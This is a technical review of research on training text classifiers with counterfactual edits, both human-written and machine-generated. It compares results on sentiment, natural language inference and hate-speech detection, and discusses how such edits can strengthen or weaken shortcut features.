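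Using more types of edit can also help. When Joshi and He did this while keeping the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose, and with all types included it exceeded the accuracy from training on ordinary pairs. Beyond about 2,000 examples, however, ordinary pairs did better, presumably because each new pair can add a feature not yet in the training data, while additional edits mostly repeat the same few types. On BoolQ, augmented data performed about as well as ordinary data at 1,000 examples, and adding more augmented data made the model worse on MultiRC.

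This helps explain why the sentiment and inference results differ. As Fan and colleagues point out, sentiment depends on relatively few features, so an editor who reverses a review is likely to change most of them. An inference can depend on a verb, a number, a place or a negation, and an editor needs to change only one of these. Film reviews are also long and take many edits to reverse, whereas the SNLI workers could often change the label by editing a word or two.

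Stronger pretraining reduces the benefit further. In the sentiment experiments by Fan and colleagues, adding human edits to the original reviews raised average accuracy on three outside datasets by 7.8 points for a Bi-LSTM, 3.0 for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa. That comparison doesn't control for the amount of data, so even the 1.3-point gain may come partly from the larger training set. Pretraining may already give RoBERTa much of what it would learn from the edits.

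### When edits strengthen a shortcut

The linear model doesn't account for the habits of people who edit sentences. For example, an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to add "not". In ordinary SNLI data, contradiction is already the most likely label for a hypothesis with a negation word. Joshi and He found that the edits strengthened this link.

They measured the effect with two sets of pairs in which negation is misleading. One adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which doesn't change its relation to the premise. A model trained on augmented data scored 49.6% on this set, compared with 57.5% for one trained on ordinary data. The other set consists of real MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a negation word but don't contradict the premises. The scores on that set were 55.7% with augmented data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

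Huang and colleagues saw the same problem on the test with the added phrase. Their augmented model, trained on the small set of originals plus thousands of edits, did worse than the model trained on the originals alone. The edits must have hurt performance on this test, since uninformative edits would have left the two models about equal.

The edits also strengthened a link between entailment and hypotheses that reuse the premise's words. Joshi and He couldn't show that this made models worse. On a test set designed to detect reliance on this link, models trained on either kind of data got less than 10% of the non-entailment examples right.

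### Sexism and hate speech

The 2021 study by Sen and colleagues covered sexism and hate speech as well as sentiment, again with training sets of equal size. BERT trained on edits did worse on text like its training data, where its macro F1 for hate speech fell from 0.98 to 0.93. On outside data, its macro F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech and from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism.

The gain for sexism is large, but a model might achieve it by learning that mentioning women makes a sentence sexist. It could learn this from edits like the published one that made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". The sexism data makes this more likely because all its edits go from sexist to harmless, and 79% of them involve a gender word.

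In a follow-up study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) looked for this error. They tested BERT on posts that mention gender or identity, some abusive and some harmless, and on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases that includes many harmless uses of identity terms. The table shows the share of abusive texts that BERT flagged, followed by the share of harmless texts it flagged.

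| Test | Trained on originals | Trained with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 36% / 16% | 67% / 37% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 43% / 32% | 59% / 49% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 56% / 36% | 76% / 43% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 65% / 24% | 87% / 8% |

In three of the four tests, the classifier trained with edits wrongly flagged harmless texts more often. Some of these texts are victims' reports of abuse, so the errors can silence the people a moderation system is meant to protect. The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, where Sen and colleagues found that the edits helped the classifier with friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They suggest that this is because more than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words.

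The classifiers trained with edits also caught more abuse, so part of the increase in false alarms may come from flagging more texts of every kind. A moderator could correct for that by raising the threshold. A rough check is to subtract the share of harmless texts flagged from the share of abusive texts flagged. This gap grew in three of the tests, including from 20 to 30 percentage points for sexist posts. In the HateCheck cases about women, it fell from 11 to 10 points, so the edits did not help the classifier tell sexist cases from harmless ones there, even though its macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

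Classifiers trained on edits that change the identity words produced the most false alarms for hate speech and, on HateCheck, for sexism. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negation, reduced the false alarms without lowering the F1 score. As in NLI, variety matters because a classifier trained on edits that always change the same words learns to look only at those words.

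### Training on the difference within a pair

All the experiments so far treat an edited text as one more training example. Training does not use the link between an edit and its original, although the difference between the two is the most informative thing about them. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) adds this link to the training objective.

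Let $x_i$ be the vector that represents the original text and $x_j$ the vector for its edited version. The gradient $g_i$ of the classifier's output at $x_i$ is the direction in which a small change would affect the output most. Their method, gradient supervision, rewards the classifier when this direction agrees with the direction of the edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS}=1-\frac{g_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert}.$$

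Suppose a review has one number for opinion and one for genre, and an edit moves it from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), so the direction of the edit is (2, 0). A linear classifier that gives both numbers a weight of 1/3 has a penalty of 0.29. A classifier with weights of 1/2 and 0 has a penalty of zero, because it responds only to what the editor changed.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of simple networks trained on Kaushik and colleagues' data. As a control, Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly paired texts.

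| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| With random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

For sentiment, the true pairs clearly matter, because random ones ruin the classifier. The gains over plain augmentation are modest, between 0.8 and 2.3 points. On MNLI, plain augmentation lowered the score and gradient supervision reversed the loss. But random pairs recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points, so most of the recovery can't come from information about what the editors changed. The final score is also less than a point higher than with the originals alone, and all the NLI scores are low.

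Gradient supervision may also worsen the effects of partial editing. The penalty pushes the classifier to ignore any feature that an edit leaves unchanged, whether it is a film's genre or a number that would have changed the inference if edited.

Fan and colleagues tried to counteract this narrow focus on edited words, which they call myopia. They add two penalties to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_P+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{IRM}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{OCD}.$$

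The term $\mathcal{L}_{IRM}$ comes from invariant risk minimisation. It treats the originals and the edits as two groups and grows if scaling the classifier's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in either group. The aim is a classifier that suits both groups equally well. To compute $\mathcal{L}_{OCD}$, they split each text's vector into a part that affects the predicted label and a remainder that doesn't. The penalty is the squared distance between the remainders of an original and its edit, because the two texts should share most of their content.

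With human edits, the two penalties together raised average accuracy on outside sentiment data by 3.7 points for a Bi-LSTM, 1.7 for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa. On MNLI the gains were 1.5, 1.2 and 1.7 points. RoBERTa reached 72.7%, below the 73.8% that Joshi and He obtained from ordinary pairs without a special objective, though the two studies trained their models differently.

It isn't obvious why the method should work, because in the linear model, no penalty that compares only the originals and the edits could distinguish spurious features from robust ones that editors never change. The gains may depend on something missing from the linear model, such as different editors changing different words.

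Fan and colleagues also give five film-review sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly after training on originals but wrongly after training with edits. One calls a film predictable but praises its style. The classifier trained on originals gave this a 99% probability of being positive, while the one trained with edits leaned slightly towards negative. When the researchers added the penalties to training with edits, RoBERTa classified all five correctly. They chose these sentences to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But they fit the idea that small edits teach a classifier to rely too much on single words and too little on sentence structure.

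### Models of 2025 and 2026

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. A limited search found no repeat of these equal-size comparisons with models from 2025 or 2026. *COFFEQA* (October 2026), a paper on training smaller models to answer questions, notes that fine-tuning large language models with counterfactual augmentation has received little attention.

Training on revised film reviews would probably help little now, because the best models that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2023 already handled such reviews well. Those models still had trouble with revised SNLI pairs, so newer models might learn more from edits to inference data. But RoBERTa did better on inference with ordinary data, and one comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is weak evidence of what would happen with a model thousands of times larger.

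## Training experiments with machine-written counterfactuals

A program can edit thousands of texts for less than people would charge, but each new text still needs a correct label. A person who reverses the meaning of a review knows what its new label should be, while a program can supply only the target label or a classifier's prediction, either of which can be wrong. Ross and colleagues therefore warned against careless use of MiCE's edits as training data, because a classifier could learn its own mistakes from them.

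How much harm a wrong label does depends on what the edit changed. Joshi and He don't consider this case, but their linear model shows why. Suppose each text has one robust and one spurious number, and the training data pairs every original with an edit that carries the opposite label. The accuracies below are for test data in which the spurious number is unrelated to the label.

| Edits in the training data | Weight on robust number | Weight on spurious number | Accuracy |
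|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 76.0% |
| All change the robust number | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Half change the robust number, half change nothing | 0.27 | −0.07 | 83.4% |
| Half change the robust number, half the spurious one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76.0% |
| All change the spurious number | 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% |

Edits that change nothing do little damage, even with the wrong label, because the same spurious number still appears under both labels. The edits that fool a classifier are those that change only the spurious number, and training on them strengthens its reliance on that number. If half the edits are of this kind, the classifier does no better than one trained without edits. Real training sets are finite, so errors that look harmless do more damage than the table shows.

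### Antonyms with the label reversed

The simplest pipeline swaps words for their opposites and reverses the label without checking the result. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, first look for words that determine the label. Their program takes a word with a large weight in a logistic regression classifier, such as "fantastic", and searches for a nearly identical text that has the opposite label and another high-weight word in its place. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" are a perfect match, so "fantastic" probably matters in its own right. Human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 words the program chose for film reviews.

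The program then replaces these words with antonyms from a dictionary. In a negative review of a free book, "boring" becomes "interesting" and the label becomes positive, so "free" now appears under both labels. The Kindle data consists of sentences from book reviews. Each table cell gives percentage accuracy on ordinary texts, then on human-edited ones.

| Edits added to the training data | IMDB reviews | Kindle sentences |
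|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Antonyms for words the program chose | 74.2 / 74.4 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Antonyms for words people chose | 77.3 / 85.7 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Human rewrites | 81.8 / 86.9 | not available |

Classifiers trained with antonym substitutions from a list of 282 hand-picked words did almost as well on edited IMDB reviews as those trained with 1,707 human rewrites. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 words, so a list of that length would have been enough. The extra text doesn't explain the gains, since cutting the augmented data to the size of the original changed accuracy by less than four points.

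Training with antonyms lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews by more than seven points when the program chose the words itself. Wang and Culotta attribute the drop to the classifier losing spurious correlations that still hold in ordinary reviews. But human rewrites also weaken such correlations and don't lower accuracy, so wrong labels and broken sentences probably contributed too.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of wrong labels on edited reviews. One reviewer finds it "amazing" that the makers of a watered-down film dared to call it *Wuthering Heights*. Changing "amazing" to "unimpressive" leaves the sentence negative, but the program labels it positive. Another reviewer loves a game but "unfortunately" had to rent a console to play it. Changing that word to "fortunately" leaves the review positive, but the program labels it negative.

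### Machine-written text with human labels

Another solution is to have a program write the edits and pay people only to label them. Wu and colleagues did this with Polyjuice, which doesn't aim for a particular label. Labelling took about 36 seconds per usable NLI edit, including time spent on edits and annotators they later rejected. They put the time to write one by hand at about two minutes, and so claim that their method takes 70% less effort.

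"Polyjuice: Generating Counterfactuals for Explaining, Evaluating, and Improving Models" compares RoBERTa models trained on equal numbers of texts. For sentiment, one model was trained on 6,000 ordinary sentences and the other on 4,000 ordinary sentences and 2,000 Polyjuice edits. The edits raised accuracy on two sets of tweets from 88.9% to 90.7% and from 84.8% to 86.4%, and on the IMDB contrast set from 92.2% to 94.0%. On four sets of reviews, accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point.

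For NLI, they added 1,574 examples of one kind to 20,000 ordinary pairs:

| Added examples | MNLI | SNLI, human-edited | DNC (varied inference problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 86.1 | 72.8 | 54.5 |
| Human-written edits | 86.6 | 73.8 | 55.8 |
| Polyjuice edits | 86.0 | 73.6 | 57.7 |

Machine-written edits were about as useful as human-written ones when people labelled both. Neither helped much on MNLI, which matches the results for human edits at equal dataset size. In a pilot study, random Polyjuice edits to NLI pairs seemed no better than ordinary data, so the researchers chose features for it to change, such as prepositions. For example, it changed "His surfboard is beneath him" to "His surfboard is next to him". The gains could disappear when there were as many edits as originals, possibly because the vocabulary became less varied.

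Labeling only the most useful edits makes better use of a person's time. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) applies active learning to Polyjuice's output for sentiment and duplicate questions. In active learning, a program selects the examples most worth adding. One version selects from a fixed pool of edits, and the other generates new edits to suit the selection rule.

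### Letting a classifier check the labels

*AutoCAD* removes people from the process. Like MiCE, it uses a classifier's gradients to choose the words to mask and a T5 model to fill the gaps for a given label. T5 can ignore the label and simply restore the original words, so its training includes a penalty for doing this. If z is the masked words, x∖z the rest of the text and y the correct label, the training minimises

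$$-\sum_t\Big[\log P(z_t\mid z_{<t},x\setminus z,y)+\alpha\sum_{y'\neq y}\log\big(1-P(z_t\mid z_{<t},x\setminus z,y')\big)\Big].$$

For "I ___ this romantic film", the first term rewards T5 for writing "loved" when the label is "positive", and the second term penalises it for writing "loved" when the label is "negative". On SNLI, this penalty raised the flip rate from 42% to 69%.

The classifier that chose the words then labels the new text, and AutoCAD discards the text if the prediction differs from the target label. This catches many failures, but the classifier learned from the original data and may rely on shortcuts in it. AutoCAD therefore edits only texts that the classifier labelled correctly, assuming that it is more likely to have used the right words in those texts. This assumption is reasonable but can fail, since a classifier can correctly label a review of a bad horror film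 negative because of the word "horror".

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over six NLI test sets that come from other sources or target known weaknesses.

| Training data | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 SNLI pairs | 60.4 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| With human edits | 65.4 | 73.3 | 78.1 |
| With AutoCAD's edits | 68.4 | 73.6 | 78.3 |

Training on AutoCAD's edits worked slightly better than training on human edits with RoBERTa, and clearly better with BERT. But AutoCAD could edit nearly all of the 20,000 pairs, while human editors had edited fewer than 2,000, so the result doesn't show that a single machine edit is as useful as a human one. The comparison also lacks a model trained on additional unedited SNLI pairs, of which there are hundreds of thousands.

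BERT-base may have gained so much partly because RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, checked the labels of the edits. A small model can improve just by imitating a better one. This can't be the only reason, though, because RoBERTa-base was trained on edits checked in the same way and gained only 1.5 points.

*AutoCAD* also tested three simpler methods that reword a text and keep its label: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with words predicted by BERT, and translating the text into another language and back. None raised any model's NLI average by as much as one point, so new wording alone doesn't explain AutoCAD's gains there. New wording may explain much of the gain for sentiment. AutoCAD raised RoBERTa-large's average on outside data and edited reviews from 90.1% to 94.0%, and translation alone raised it to 92.8%. But translation was less reliable, and it lowered BERT-large's average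 by almost seven points.

### GPT-3 with a separate teacher

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) generates counterfactuals with one model and checks them with another. It splits an NLI premise into phrases, removes one at a time and prompts GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the premise-hypothesis pair gets a new label. It tries every phrase because there is no way to know in advance which one will flip the label.

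Simple rules then discard text copied from the prompt, new negation words, and premises that repeat too much of the hypothesis. The rules on negation and repetition guard against shortcuts that human edits had strengthened. After that, a DeBERTa model specialised in NLI calculates how much the edit has raised the probability of the new label l′:

$$\Delta=p(l'\mid P',H)-p(l'\mid P,H),$$

where P and P′ are the old and new premises and H is the hypothesis. An edit that raises the probability of entailment from 0.1 to 0.9 has a Δ of 0.8. Only edits with a large rise go into the training data.

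Annotators who saw only the new pairs gave 83.1% of a sample the intended label, compared with 82.6% for human edits. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data is more accurate than human-written data, but with a sample of 510 pairs, a gap of half a point is well within chance. GPT-3 did better than people at turning contradictions into entailments (92% against 82%) and worse at turning neutral pairs into contradictions (76% against 86%). In the second case, it tended to add details that left the pair neutral, whereas people often just added "not".

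Small models trained with DISCO's edits scored about 6 points higher on NLI stress tests than models trained without augmentation, and 2 points higher on data from other sources. They were also 10% more consistent on pairs of original and edited texts. Some of this improvement may come from the teacher model's knowledge of NLI rather than from the use of counterfactuals. Researchers could separate the two effects by also training models on an equal number of ordinary pairs chosen or labeled by the same teacher.

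### More variety from retrieved text

Joshi and He found that human edits help less when they keep changing the same features. GPT-3 also tends to make obvious edits. When asked to contradict "My taxes are $135", it wrote "My taxes are not $135". *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) got more varied edits by giving GPT-3 words from other texts. In this case, GPT-3 wrote that the taxes were "probably over $135".

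Their program searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but would have a different label. The search model learns to rank human edits highly and to reject paraphrases, which keep the original label. GPT-3 then edits the original using words from the sentences found and following four human-written examples, so the method still depends on human work.

Dixit and colleagues edited the same 1,700 IMDB reviews as the Mechanical Turk workers and added the edits to a much larger set of ordinary reviews. Unlike the human edits, the machine-written ones went in with some wrong labels. Accuracy is in per cent:

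| Added to the IMDB reviews | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Retrieved sentences, unedited | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3's edits | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-3's edits with retrieved words | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that variety helps, because GPT-3 wrote both sets of edits. The retrieved words added more than two points on tweets and SST-2, and about one on the contrast set. They made no difference on Yelp, even though they came from Yelp reviews, so familiarity with the test domain doesn't seem to explain the gains.

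Training on GPT-3's edits worked as well as or better than training on human edits when classifiers were tested on text from other sources, but not when they were tested on the contrast set. Training on unedited retrieved sentences lowered accuracy on the contrast set, probably because a different sentence with the opposite label doesn't show which words change the label.

### Minimal edits and looser rewrites

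Howard and colleagues suspected that small edits were too simple and often unnatural, so they allowed their program to write a largely new sentence about the same things. It picks out the subject matter of the original, such as "film" and "source material", and has GPT-2 write a sentence that includes those words. The GPT-2 model has trained only on sentences with the target sentiment. The program looks for the sentence s that maximises

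$$p(s\mid x)-\lambda\sum_j(1-C_j),$$

where x is the opening of the original and $C_j$ is 1 if the sentence contains the j-th required word and 0 if it doesn't. With a large λ, missing a required word is very costly.

The looser version keeps only the first word of the original, and the tighter version keeps the longest opening that sounds neutral. For the review of the game that needed a rented console, the tighter version kept the part about renting and beating the game, then added that the reviewer couldn't recommend it. The looser version produced a short new complaint.

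Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences in every case. In all rows but the first, 2,203 of these were edits. The scores are percentages averaged over 30 runs.

| Kind of edit | IMDB contrast set | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Wang and Culotta's antonyms | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Tighter rewrites | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
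| Looser rewrites | 88.2 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| Human edits | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

With training sets of equal size, the antonyms gave no clear advantage over ordinary sentences on outside data. Both kinds of rewrite did somewhat better, gaining about one point on Twitter and 1.5 on Amazon. The table leaves out SST-2, where the rewrites did best, because the GPT-2 models had trained on all of it, including the test sentences.

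These results don't show that larger edits are better in themselves. The human edits were much smaller than either kind of rewrite, yet training on them gave the highest scores on the contrast set and Twitter and worked about as well elsewhere. The rewrites could have beaten antonym substitution because it produces clumsy text and changes the sentiment less often. When Howard and colleagues compared closer and more distant rewrites from their own program, the closer ones did better on most test sets. Removing the required words made the results worse on all but one test set.

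Many of the labels were also wrong. When the researchers checked a small sample, only about half of the tighter rewrites had changed the sentiment, and the antonyms and another minimal-edit method did worse. Such data can still help, which is consistent with the linear model, where a failed edit does little harm if it doesn't introduce a new shortcut.

Increasing the number of tighter rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 kept improving accuracy on the IMDB contrast set, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off.

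### LLM-written edits in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-3 models behind CORE and DISCO are long out of date, and newer LLMs should make fewer labelling mistakes. Several recent pipelines use a short prompt for work that once required a trained editor. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the LLM is allowed to edit only the premise. The paper finds that hypotheses containing phrases such as "a human" and "is outdoors" are labelled entailment more than 80% of the time. Pairing the same hypothesis with new premises and new labels should weaken that link.

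*SALAD* (2025) uses LLM-written edits for contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to give similar vectors to texts that belong together and different vectors to texts that don't. Each edit serves as a text that doesn't belong with its original. For NLI, SALAD uses only edits that switch the label between entailment and contradiction. CORE also excluded the neutral label, which it found too hard to distinguish from the other two. Excluding neutral avoids many wrong labels, but the classifier then sees no counterfactual examples of neutral pairs.

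A small classifier might also benefit from LLM-written text because the text is fluent and varied, whether or not the label has changed. A fair test therefore needs LLM-written paraphrases as a control. *CoBA* (2025), which uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into simple statements and rebuild it, includes this control. Its baselines include ChatGPT paraphrases, human edits and AutoCAD, and its classifiers range from BERT to the more recent ModernBERT.

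The classifiers in these studies are small, whereas *Macro* (2026) fine-tunes an LLM, Gemma 3 12B, on two multilingual classification datasets. A rewrite goes into the training data only if the model itself gives it the new label, so the model's labeling mistakes can end up in the data it is trained on.

In that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning already provided most of the improvement over the untrained model, so counterfactuals could add little. Macro's rewrites still raised accuracy slightly on both datasets. Rewrites from a weaker method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%, so the quality of the rewrites still matters with a recent LLM. These scores come from the ordinary test sets, where spurious features can still be useful, so they don't show whether the counterfactuals made the model rely less on such features.

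*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) adds LLM-written counterfactuals to classifiers' training data and tests the classifiers on human-written counterfactuals as well as ordinary data. Adding counterfactuals in several languages worked better than adding only English ones, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The gain may come from having more training text in those languages rather than from the counterfactual edits.

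*iFlip* has a similar limitation. Its baseline model trains on the original texts alone, while its augmented model also trains on a counterfactual for each original and so has twice as many training texts.
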